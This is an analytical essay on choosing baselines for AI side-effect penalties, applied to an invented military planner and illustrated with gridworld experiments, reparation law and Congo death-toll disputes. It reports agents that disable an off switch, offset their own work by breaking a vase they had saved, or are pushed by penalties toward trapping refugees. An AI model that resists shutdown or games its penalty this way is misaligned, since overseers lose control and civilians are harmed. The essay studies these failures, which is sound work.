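# Choosing the Baseline for Side-Effect Penalties in War

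## What a side-effect penalty measures, and why war is a hard case

A side-effect penalty lowers an AI system's reward when the system causes changes beyond its task. Researchers also call it an impact measure or an impact regularizer. To measure what the system caused, designers compare the world with a reference state called the baseline. In most published examples, nobody is harmed in the baseline, as when a robot stands still in a room. In a war, people die whether or not the system acts, and the enemy's choices affect every alternative, so the same campaign can count as a harm or a benefit depending on the baseline. The AI system considered here is a planner, which proposes or directs a military campaign.

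### What a reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to collect a numerical reward, and problems arise when the reward leaves something out. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the standard example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its direct path. If the reward depends only on reaching the other side, the robot walks through the vase. Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

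The designer could add a term to the reward for vases, but would then need one for the carpet and another for the cat. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. Designers focus on the task, so they anticipate most of what belongs in the task part. The environment part has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task, and nobody can list all of that. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves (Lindner and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work by Shah and others), so a general penalty on large changes gets much of the environment part roughly right without such a list.

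The shortcut has a simple form:

R = R_spec − λ · d(s_t, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down. The state of the world at time t is s_t, and b is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s_t and b into a number. The scale λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much to subtract from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

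*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show what λ does. In one, a robot breaks a vase to save a few steps. In the other, a robot breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but the penalty should prevent only the first. To do this, λ must be high enough for the penalty to outweigh the small value of the shortcut, but low enough that the penalty doesn't outweigh the larger value of the omelette. Finding that range is hard. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump straight from a system that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. λ also has to convert units, because omelettes and vases aren't measured on the same scale.

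The literature has three standard candidates for b, each with a known weakness. The starting-state baseline is the world at a fixed earlier date, which for a planner means before the war. It can lead the system to interfere by preventing or reversing changes it did not cause. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the system done nothing since it was switched on. It can lead to offsetting, in which the system undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the system done nothing in place of its latest action. It misses delayed harm unless it is combined with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the system does nothing from then on.

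All this assumes that "doing nothing" can be defined. Toy environments have a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing, but Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that the idea is much less well defined outside them. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds another requirement, which is implicit in b and d. Calculating them takes a model good enough to predict how the world would go with and without the action, which is easy for a room with a vase.

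### Three ways to count a difference

Most deviation measures in this research share one structure, which Krakovna and colleagues write as a weighted sum:

d(s, b) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over the things the penalty takes into account, V_x measures how well a given state does on x, and w_x is the weight given to x. In relative reachability, each x is a possible state of the world, and V_x is how easily the system could still reach it. Breaking a vase scores badly because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. In a related measure, attainable utility, each x is one of a set of other goals, and V_x is how well the system could do at it.

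The function f determines how gains and losses count. A truncated measure counts losses and ignores gains, so f(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. An absolute measure penalizes change in either direction, so f(z) = |z|. Krakovna and colleagues tested both of these, but not a signed measure, f(z) = z, which penalizes losses and lets gains offset them.

There is a decent argument for penalizing improvements as well as losses, as absolute measures do. Krakovna and colleagues ran a test in a gridworld, a small simulated board, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents under truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents under the absolute versions left it alone. These measures track the agent's own reach, and a designer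 may well want to penalize a machine for increasing it. Krakovna and colleagues also note that an absolute measure gets in the way of desirable change. That drawback is greater when the measured quantity is something like the number of people alive, and the off-switch argument doesn't apply there.

Someone also has to choose which quantity the penalty measures. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty treats a kilogram of oxygen the same as a kilogram of poison, so the controller may choose a reaction that makes little waste, most of it toxic. No value of λ fixes this, because a high one shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of poison. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna doubted that anyone could build an impact measure that is both useful and free of human values.

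### When doing nothing is dangerous

The usual baselines assume that the default is safe, which is easy to miss because it is true in nearly all the examples. A cleaning robot, for instance, is harmless when it stops moving. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the system driving it does nothing. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which at every moment uses what would happen if the system let go of the wheel then. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the system took over from a human driver at speed, since the car was already moving when the comparison began.

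When the default action leads to disaster, the penalty fails to discourage ordinary carelessness. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a no-op always results in a crash. The system receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

For the car, there is at least an obvious place to start looking for a safe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better kind of inaction, though they doubt that anyone can define it independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts write a safe policy by hand. They also call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before impact regularizers are usable in such tasks. A safe baseline looks even harder to find in war. An army can press on, hold its line, cease fire or withdraw,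 and civilians may die under all four, in numbers that depend on what the enemy does next.

War also undercuts the reason for penalising change. Penalising change worked as a shortcut in the room because people had arranged the room to suit themselves. In an invaded province, the invader has partly shaped the present arrangement, so a rule against disturbing it protects the occupation as well as the water supply.

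### An invented province

The following case and its numbers are invented. An enemy has invaded a province of one million people, and the planner's task is to recover it. The penalty tracks civilian deaths from all causes over twelve months. If the last year before the war repeated itself, 10,000 civilians would die. If the planner's side stopped fighting, 16,000 would die. If human staff continued their existing plan, 15,000 would die. Under the planner's campaign, 14,000 would die.

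The signed penalty, before scaling by λ, is the number of deaths under the campaign minus the number in the baseline.

| Baseline | Deaths in baseline | Deaths under the campaign | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pre-war year repeats | 10,000 | 14,000 | +4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The planner's side stops fighting | 16,000 | 14,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Human staff continue their existing plan | 15,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

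The campaign is the same in every row. It results in 4,000 more deaths than in the pre-war year, but 2,000 fewer than if the fighting ended. The lower two rows are both versions of "the system does nothing". In one, the army stops, and in the other, people plan without the machine.

The absolute measure counts the 2,000 lives the planner saves relative to stopping as side effects, and λ sets how heavily they are penalized. Suppose recovering the province earns 100 points and stopping earns none. With stopping as the baseline, the campaign scores 100 − 2,000λ under the absolute measure, while stopping scores zero because a baseline never deviates from itself. A cautious designer would normally raise λ, but once it exceeds 0.05, the planner scores higher by stopping, and 2,000 more civilians die.

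Suppose a second campaign would also recover the province, with 13,000 deaths. With stopping as the baseline, the absolute measure gives it a penalty of 3,000 and the original campaign a penalty of only 2,000, so the planner prefers the deadlier plan. The truncated measure gives both a penalty of zero, so it doesn't distinguish them. Only the signed measure favors the plan with fewer deaths. With the pre-war year as the baseline, all three measures favor the second campaign, because both campaigns exceed 10,000 deaths and the measures differ only in how they treat improvements on the baseline.

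If the planner cannot influence the baseline, changing it under the signed measure adds the same amount to every plan's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. The chosen plan's penalty does change, and might be 4,000 against one baseline and −2,000 against another. A rule that forbids plans above a fixed penalty may therefore allow a plan under one baseline and forbid it under another. With truncated and absolute measures, the choice of baseline can also change which plan ranks best.

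Civilian deaths are a crude measure. The count leaves out the wounded, the displaced, soldiers on both sides, and what life under occupation would be like after the first twelve months. A fuller measure would add terms for these, and each term would need its own baseline value.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a side-effect penalty can keep an agent from rescuing someone. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square quickly, and smashing a vat does irreversible damage. In one layout, an agent with only the task reward rescued the trapped person at a rate of 0.987. Adding a side-effect penalty reduced the rate to 0.003 and left nearly every vat intact.

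The drop in the rescue rate is less damning because the unpenalised agent rescued the person by accident, while taking a shortcut that the vat obstructed. In another layout, where saving the person meant a detour, it rescued nobody with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore removed behaviour that happened to help, without replacing it, but there was no motive to help for it to suppress. When Tong and colleagues added a separate term that rewarded the agent for the other party's welfare, the rescue rate returned to 0.998 with the penalty still in force. For the province, this suggests that a penalty on disturbance will not protect civilians by itself, and that the reward must also give positive weight to their survival.

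### Proportionality and necessity

Just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy that asks when and how people may fight wars, has two requirements that resemble parts of the formula. Proportionality requires that the harm of a war, or of an act in it, not be excessive relative to the good it achieves. Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same aim.

Krakovna's definition of a side effect, an impact that is unnecessary for the objective, is close to a necessity test. The scale λ partly serves as a proportionality test, since it sets how much harm a given amount of success can outweigh. Necessity depends on the baseline much less than proportionality does. If the second campaign recovers the province with 13,000 deaths, the one with 14,000 fails necessity (on this count of harm). That holds for every row of the table, because the comparison is between two ways of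 winning.

Judging proportionality requires choosing among the figures in the table, because no one can decide whether the harm is excessive without first saying how large it is. Those figures range from 4,000 additional deaths to 2,000 fewer. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline would get the size of the harm wrong, whatever the value of λ.

### What AI does in military planning now

The planner in the example does more than any system described in public sources, but parts of it exist. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a US government platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to defense officials, they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign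 against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that at a conference in September, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a colleague said it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. These figures come from officials who are promoting the system, and the target counts don't measure how the war would have gone without it.

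Besides finding targets, Maven recommends strike options and ranks courses of action, and a human gives the final go-ahead, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. In April 2026, the policy group ARI noted that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, reportedly runs inside Maven.

The US military is also developing AI for campaign planning itself. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project launched on June 25, and its agents are meant to recommend courses of action under human supervision, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. An older project, Thunderforge, aimed to use language models and simulated wargames in campaign development at two American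 commands, according to Defense One (2025).

In all of these a human decides, but how the options are scored may still matter. In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, one team used a planning aid built on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The aid proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into play, yet one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the episode and rightly calls its evidence anecdotal. But if officers can anchor on a plan with a visible flaw, they are unlikely to notice when a ranking rests on the wrong baseline, because that error is not visible in the ranking.

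None of these accounts shows a military system that uses a side-effect penalty. The Department of War's official release on Agent Network, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises testing, oversight and "the reduction of collateral risk", but doesn't mention a penalty term. This is weak evidence, since press releases don't normally describe reward functions. However, a system that ranks courses of action needs some criterion for ranking them. If that criterion measures expected harm as a difference from some alternative, the system already uses a baseline, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

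The agents in this research also differ from the systems in service. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Later researchers applied attainable utility in more complex simulations, but the vat experiment of 2025 again used a small gridworld, where agents learned by trial and error. Maven and Thunderforge draw on language models, and none of the experiments above tested a side-effect penalty on an agent of that kind.

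## The state before the war as the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the notation above, b = s_0, and s_0 stays the same however long the system runs. For the planner, s_0 is the province before the invasion: where people lived, who governed them, which bridges stood and how many people died in a year.

The starting state, s_0, is attractive as a baseline because people observed it, so they need only a record of it. Both inaction baselines describe a world that never happened. Krakovna and colleagues computed them in their experiments with a perfect model of the environment, which nobody has for a war. The starting-state baseline also did well in their off-switch test, where agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, even the truncated ones. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

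In the published definition, s_0 is the state in which the designer deploys the agent. If a government switches its planner on in the third month of an invasion, s_0 includes the occupation, and the planner is penalized for ending it. So the designer has to choose an earlier date by hand, and the planner's only information about the state on that date comes from surviving records.

### The sushi experiment

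The standard objection to this baseline is that it leads to interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in an early experiment, using a gridworld modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can step into the dish's square on the way, which knocks the sushi off the belt, or take another route of the same length that leaves the sushi alone.

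Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is intact. The starting-state baseline counts this as a loss, even though the agent didn't cause it. With this baseline, agents trained with either relative reachability or attainable utility learned to prevent the loss by knocking the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is interference, they scored 0, averaged over 20 runs, which was worse than the 0.8 scored by agents with no penalty. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, so there is no difference to penalize.

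Krakovna and colleagues also tried a cruder deviation measure called unreachability, which depends only on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state. It produced no interference, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum, and the agents behaved much as if there were no penalty.

The agents were simple, the board was tiny, and the two routes were otherwise equally good, so even a small penalty could decide between them. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the penalty's effect but not its strength. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and reported the best one for each penalty, so a badly chosen λ doesn't explain the result. In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel treated the objection as decisive and didn't pursue the baseline further, because that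 much stagnation didn't seem desirable in the real world.

### What the planner pays for

In the invented province, if the planner's side stops fighting, 6,000 more civilians die than in the pre-war year, so stopping carries a signed penalty of 6,000 before scaling. The formula has no term for who killed them, so the penalty is the same even if the enemy is responsible for nearly all of the extra deaths.

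An incentive to interfere isn't obviously bad when the penalty counts deaths. The agent in the restaurant shouldn't have taken away sushi that the person wanted, but civilians in the province don't want the enemy to shell them, and the designers would welcome a planner that lowers its penalty by preventing the shelling. Using the penalty as a hard limit causes a problem, though. Suppose the rule forbids any plan with a penalty above 2,500. Stopping scores 6,000, the human staff's plan scores 5,000, and the two campaigns score 4,000 and 3,000. The rule forbids all four options, including stopping, because deaths caused by the enemy count toward the limit.

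An unreachability measure would do no better. No plan can bring back the dead, so the pre-war state becomes unreachable once the first person is killed. From then on, a careful plan and a massacre both receive the maximum penalty.

The push toward interference does real damage once the penalty covers more than deaths. A designer would reasonably include displacement, since being driven from home is a harm. Suppose 200,000 people flee the province by the one open road, and each absent resident counts for 0.02 of a death. Their absence adds 4,000 to the penalty. Now suppose that closing the road would keep them at home, where 3,000 of them would die. The planner's options are:

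- Road open: 4,000 (deaths above the pre-war year) + 4,000 (absence) = 8,000
- Road closed: 7,000 (deaths above the pre-war year) + 0 (absence) = 7,000

The planner scores better by trapping the refugees whenever the weight on absence exceeds 3,000 / 200,000, or 0.015. A designer who knew those figures could set a lower weight, but the threshold depends on how dangerous it is to stay, which changes from week to week. The planner would have a similar incentive to force refugees back after the fighting, including those who had settled elsewhere and didn't want to return.

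A peace settlement raises the same problem over a longer period. Suppose both sides agree that one district will govern itself, which it didn't do before the war. The difference from s_0 is now permanent, and the planner pays for it at every step. If the penalty is d a month and the planner discounts the future by a factor γ per month, the total is

λ(d + γd + γ²d + …) = λd / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 this is 100λd. Even a small monthly penalty gives the planner a large incentive to undermine the agreement, unless its task reward includes keeping the peace. The planner would incur this penalty even if everyone in the district preferred the new arrangement, because absolute measures penalize any difference. A truncated measure would help only if the designer had specified that self-government counts as a gain.

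### Which date to choose

In the first section, the baseline was the pre-war year, and the campaign with fewer deaths had the smaller deviation on all three measures. That result depended on the pre-war year being calm. Suppose instead that foreign sanctions had cut off medicine to the province for several years, and the enemy had begun shelling it a year before invading. The planner's campaign still results in 14,000 deaths.

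| Year used as s_0 | Conditions | Deaths that year | Signed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years before the invasion | Peace and open trade | 9,000 | +5,000 |
| Three years before | Sanctions | 12,000 | +2,000 |
| Last year before | Sanctions and shelling | 15,000 | −1,000 |

With the last year as the baseline, the campaign looks like an improvement. The absolute measure goes wrong again. It gives this campaign a penalty of 1,000 and the campaign with 13,000 deaths a penalty of 2,000, so the planner picks this one, even though it is deadlier. The truncated measure gives both a penalty of zero.

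The choice of baseline date determines which earlier harms count as normal. Using the last normal year penalizes the planner for deaths from sanctions that it didn't impose and may have no power to lift. But if the planner's own government imposed the sanctions, a date after they began is worse, because the government has raised the baseline number of deaths by harming the province, and the planner's penalty is smaller. A government could do this on purpose by blockading a region before recording s_0. Averaging over ten years would reduce the effect, though a long blockade would still raise the average.

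### How the law of reparation divides the work

The same choice arises in international law when a state has to repair the damage from an unlawful act. Article 35 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (a UN body of legal experts) adopted in 2001, uses a starting-state baseline. It requires the responsible state to restore the situation that existed before the act.

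The older standard comes from the *Chorzów Factory* case. In 1922, Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia. In 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation should restore the situation that would probably have existed without the unlawful act. The court therefore wanted experts to estimate what the factory was worth when Poland took it and what it would have been worth by 1928 if its owners had kept it and developed it as similar firms had developed. Germany and Poland settled before the experts finished.

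In its commentary, the commission acknowledges both definitions of restitution but prefers the narrower one for a practical reason, which is that applying it requires assessing only the facts, not what would have happened otherwise. It also says that the wider definition blurs restitution, which is one form of reparation, with the general duty to repair. But the commission kept the *Chorzów* standard for that general duty. Article 31 requires full reparation, and Article 36 requires compensation for any damage that restitution doesn't repair. If a state seizes a ship and returns it a year later, the return is restitution, but the owner has still lost a year's earnings. Compensating the owner for them requires estimating what the ship would have earned.

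A designer could divide the penalty in the same way. A pre-war record is enough for things that people can return, such as a house or a waterworks. A count of lives lost to the war needs the second kind of comparison, because lives can't be returned.

The law also has limits that the formula lacks. A state must repair only the injury that its unlawful act caused, whereas b = s_0 covers every change since the chosen date. Article 35 doesn't require restitution when it is materially impossible or when its burden is out of all proportion to its benefit. Under Article 45 an injured state can waive its claim, as it might in a peace settlement, but the planner in the self-governing district would still incur the penalty after such a settlement.

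### The dispute over deaths in the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed reparation from Uganda in a case at the International Court of Justice. The annexes to one filing in the case (International Court of Justice, 2018) include studies whose estimates of the war's deaths range from 0.2 million to 5.4 million. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline.

The highest figure comes from the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization that ran five mortality surveys between 2000 and 2007. Researchers asked households who had died, and worked out excess deaths:

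excess deaths = (measured death rate − normal death rate) × population × months

The first survey covered five areas in eastern Congo. Les Roberts, who presented it at the Carnegie Endowment (2000), reported between 2.6 and 12.2 deaths per 1,000 people per month, against a regional norm of 1.5. Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues reported the fifth survey, of 14,000 households across all 11 provinces, in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*. They found a national rate of 2.2 for January 2006 to April 2007 and estimated 5.4 million excess deaths since August 1998. Only 0.4 percent of the deaths in that survey were violent. Unlike a count of people shot, a count of extra deaths from malaria and diarrhea depends entirely on the baseline.

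Coghlan and colleagues used the average death rate for sub-Saharan Africa as their baseline, which was 1.5 and later 1.4, rather than the country's own pre-war rate. UNICEF had put the country's rate at 1.2 before the war of 1996, and two sources gave 1.25 for 1998, when the second war began. Coghlan and colleagues called the higher baseline conservative because it gives fewer excess deaths, and they had reservations about the pre-war figures. The country had held no census for more than 20 years. The pre-war state therefore largely lacked its supposed advantage as a baseline, that people had observed it.

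The Human Security Report Project, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, argued in 2010 that the normal rate was still too low. The Congo was at or near the bottom of the region on almost every development indicator, so the regional average understated its normal death rate. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) gives the project's preferred rate as 2.0, the rate for western Congo in 2000. According to the summary in African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), a higher baseline cut the last three surveys' estimate from more than 2.8 million deaths to less than 900,000. The project rejected the first two surveys' estimates because their samples were not representative.

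The fifth survey's figures show why the result is so sensitive to the normal death rate. This table combines three normal rates with the survey's national death rate of 2.2, its population estimate of 59.9 million and the 16 months it covered. The results are rounded calculations, not published estimates.

| Normal rate (deaths per 1,000 per month) | Basis | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's pre-war figure | 958,000 |
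| 1.4 | Average for sub-Saharan Africa | 767,000 |
| 2.0 | Western Congo in 2000 | 192,000 |

Raising the normal rate from 1.4 to 2.0 cuts the estimated death toll by three quarters. Working region by region, Coghlan and colleagues estimated 727,000 deaths, with a range of 522,000 to 1.05 million to allow for uncertainty about the death rates and the population. They took the normal rate as given when calculating that range, and the figure in the bottom row is far outside it.

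The project also considered a hypothetical in which the national mortality rate averaged 2.0 over the following ten years. The IRC's method would then add 5.8 million deaths to the toll, while a baseline of 2.0 would add none.

HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports* quotes a reply in which the IRC and its partner, the Burnet Institute, said their methods were sound and showed that millions had died, and accused the project of "poor scholarship". Congo Research Group sided with the IRC on the baseline, objecting that the war had probably already affected western Congo's death rate by 2000. This is a good objection because a rate measured during a war may include some of the deaths one is trying to count.

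The later surveys don't settle what the normal rate was. In 2006–07 the west still had a rate of 2.0, after about four years largely free of conflict. That could mean 2.0 was normal there, or that recovery from war is slow, as Coghlan and colleagues argue from cases such as Sierra Leone. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998–2004*, instead reconstructed the population from a census and three household surveys. Their findings supported neither the estimate of 5.4 million nor the estimate of 0.2 million from Lambert and Lohlé-Tart (2008), in *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts*. Kapend and colleagues recommend publishing a range of plausible estimates instead of a single best one, which seems right when the normal rate is this uncertain.

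Even a perfect pre-war record would have been a flawed baseline, because death rates change for reasons unrelated to war. In *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based* (2010), the project's director, Mack, described a review of 18 African countries between 1970 and 2007. In 78 percent of the conflicts, child mortality was lower at the end than at the beginning. Mack argued that child mortality has long been falling across the developing world, and that recent wars have rarely killed enough people to reverse the national trend. Roberts objected that the project should have looked at the people the conflicts affected, and Mack replied that it was studying national rates.

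A fall in mortality during a war doesn't show that the war caused no deaths, since mortality might have fallen further without it. With the pre-war year as the baseline, a vaccination campaign during the war would lower the planner's penalty, and a drought would raise it.

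## Doing nothing from the outset as the baseline

Under the starting-state baseline, a drought raises the planner's penalty because the pre-war year had no drought. The initial inaction baseline also starts at s_0, but it follows how the world would have developed from there without the system. A drought that would have come anyway therefore appears in both the baseline and the actual outcome, and doesn't raise the penalty. This baseline also requires no record of the pre-war province when a planner enters service in the third month of an invasion.

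Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the system takes the no-op. The baseline at time t is then

b_t = N(N(… N(s_0) …)), with N applied t times

After six months, b_t is the state the province would be in if the planner had done nothing from the start. Chance affects what happens, so Naiff and Goel treat b_t as a random variable, with a probability for each possible state.

### Silent, or never deployed

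In the 2018 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. In an older version of the baseline, from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), the AI is never turned on at all. They imagine that the start signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given that the gas blocked the signal. Blocking can be extremely unlikely, so the designers almost certainly get to use their AI, but the distribution is still well defined.

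The two versions differ because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. An army that installs a planner may reassign the officers who used to plan, and an enemy that hears of the planner may disperse its forces. These changes count towards the planner's penalty if the baseline is a world without the planner, but not if the baseline is a planner that is installed but silent, because then they happen in the baseline too.

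Armstrong and Levinstein mention a problem with the never-deployed version in a footnote. If the signal failed, people would probably try again, and an army at war certainly would. The baseline would then be a world in which the planner started a day late and ran much the same campaign, so almost any campaign would get a penalty near zero. The designer therefore has to stipulate that nobody turns on this planner, or a similar one, later in the war.

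*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models the case in which no agent is deployed with a separate set of dynamics rather than a no-op. People can go on acting and improving things under those dynamics. This suits a war better than a baseline in which the agent is present but does nothing, because officers would still be running an army that had no planner.

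### What happens by default

The baseline is meant to filter out changes that the system didn't cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers a test of this, which removes the task reward and scores the agent only on the side-effect term. If any policy then scores better than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

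Their own side-effect term rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, it fails the sushi restaurant test because the agent can preserve future tasks involving the sushi by taking the dish away from the diner. The researchers fix this by giving the agent full credit for any task on which it is at least as well placed as it would be under the baseline policy. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when there is no randomness. In the experiments, agents that computed the term exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network approximated the term, adding the baseline reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05.

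Krakovna and her co-authors stress that the baseline policy describes what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe or effective. A bad outcome under the default isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, write that the baseline should represent a safe policy, but the province has no safe default.

I think the causal reading is more useful for this baseline, as long as nobody mistakes a penalty of zero for approval. A zero penalty means only that the campaign kills as many people as would have died anyway. Just war theorists have argued over the separate question of whether the alternative must itself be permissible. The 2020 paper also leaves the choice of baseline policy, which is most of the problem in war, to later work.

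### Three ways for an army to do nothing

In a gridworld, the no-op is one of the available actions. In a war, "the planner does nothing" could mean that human staff take over, that the forces stop fighting, or that the last orders keep running unattended. The invented case already has figures for the first two. Suppose that 17,500 civilians would die under unattended orders, because guns keep firing at positions that the enemy has left and refugees have since entered. The planner's campaign still results in 14,000 deaths.

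| What "doing nothing" means | Deaths in baseline | Signed penalty of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff take over | 15,000 | −1,000 |
| Forces stop fighting | 16,000 | −2,000 |
| The last orders keep running unattended | 17,500 | −3,500 |

The worse the default is, the better the campaign looks. Suppose the planner proposes another campaign, with 15,800 deaths, and a rule rejects any plan that is worse than doing nothing. The plan fails if the baseline is the human staff's plan, because it causes 800 more deaths, but it passes if the baseline is a halt (200 fewer deaths) or unattended orders (1,700 fewer).

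The human version requires the designer to forecast what a group of officers would have decided over twelve months. The designer could simply freeze the plan they had on the day the machine planner started. But the officers would have revised that plan after the first setback, so freezing it probably makes them look worse than they are. Alternatively, a staff could keep planning alongside the machine planner. That takes up officers' time, and by the sixth month they are looking at a war the machine planner has already changed, so their plan no longer shows what they would have done without it.

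A command that wants its planner to look good also has an incentive to supply a weak staff plan. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) addresses a similar problem in insurance. There, an AI agent pays a charge for each action with outside effects, based on how much riskier the action is than a safe default. The contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator can't see the charge and then pick the default that makes it smallest. Fixing the staff plan in advance would prevent the same manipulation, but a command could still submit a weak plan at the start.

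Chen also points out that the penalty isn't uniquely defined until someone has specified both the default action and the policy that follows it. "Human staff take over" specifies who makes the first decision, but not what they do for the rest of the year.

To use a halt as the baseline, the designer has to specify which activities stop. An army could stop advancing but keep shooting back, or stop shooting but keep its blockade and air defenses. The designer also needs to forecast how the enemy would respond, which is a large enough problem to need its own section.

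The unattended-orders baseline needs the least guesswork about one's own side, because nobody on that side decides anything. The designer needs only a list of the orders in force at s_0 and a simulation that carries them out. This baseline is also the closest match to the gridworld no-op, where the conveyor belt keeps moving while the agent stands still. But no army would tolerate such a situation for long, and this baseline scores the planner more favorably than the other two.

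If the planner commands directly and nobody steps in, whether the baseline is a halt or unattended orders may depend on a technical detail, when orders expire. Once the planner goes silent, the units stop if their orders expire unless someone renews them, but carry on if the orders stand until someone cancels them. Changing the expiry rule would therefore move the baseline by 1,500 deaths, even if the planner's campaign stayed the same.

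### Advice and command

For a planner that advises, the natural baseline is the human staff's plan. If the planner gave no advice, the officers would write their own plan, as they did before they had the planner. Comparing against the staff's plan shows what the advice changed.

An absolute measure, however, penalizes the planner for the 1,000 lives it saves compared with the staff's plan. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated a general form of this problem. They suggest that a human or a simpler program should answer if the AI is never turned on, so that giving an answer isn't itself a large change. But a low-impact AI would then imitate the human perfectly and do nothing more.

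They get around this by comparing only worlds in which the advice turned out well. In their example, someone wants stock tips and announces a year later that the advice was good. The AI must have a low impact *given that announcement*. It can then raise the chance of success, but the successful world should look like one in which a human adviser had got lucky.

In the province example, the announcement would be that the army has recovered the province. Suppose the staff's plan succeeds half the time, with 14,400 deaths when it succeeds and 15,600 when it fails, for an average of 15,000. The planner's campaign recovers the province with 14,000 deaths, so its signed penalty given success is −400. Of the 1,000 lives it saves, 600 come from winning more reliably and 400 from winning with less harm. The distinction is useful because the 400 bears on necessity. But the staff's plan must have a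 reasonable chance of success, because if it almost never succeeds, the campaign is being compared with a few very unusual worlds.

This baseline is harder to apply to a planner that commands. If the planner issues orders directly, there may be no staff left who could take over, and the −1,000 then comes from comparing the campaign with one run by people who don't exist. The designer can fix this by building the default instead of assuming it. The army keeps a human staff ready, and control passes to them whenever the planner is silent. Exercises could then test how well the handover works. This seems the best option for a commanding planner, though it may get worse over time. Officers who have never planned without the machine will probably do it badly, which raises deaths in the baseline and improves the planner's score.

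### The vase and the freed town

The best-known fault of the initial inaction baseline is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to lower the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its 50 points, then lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

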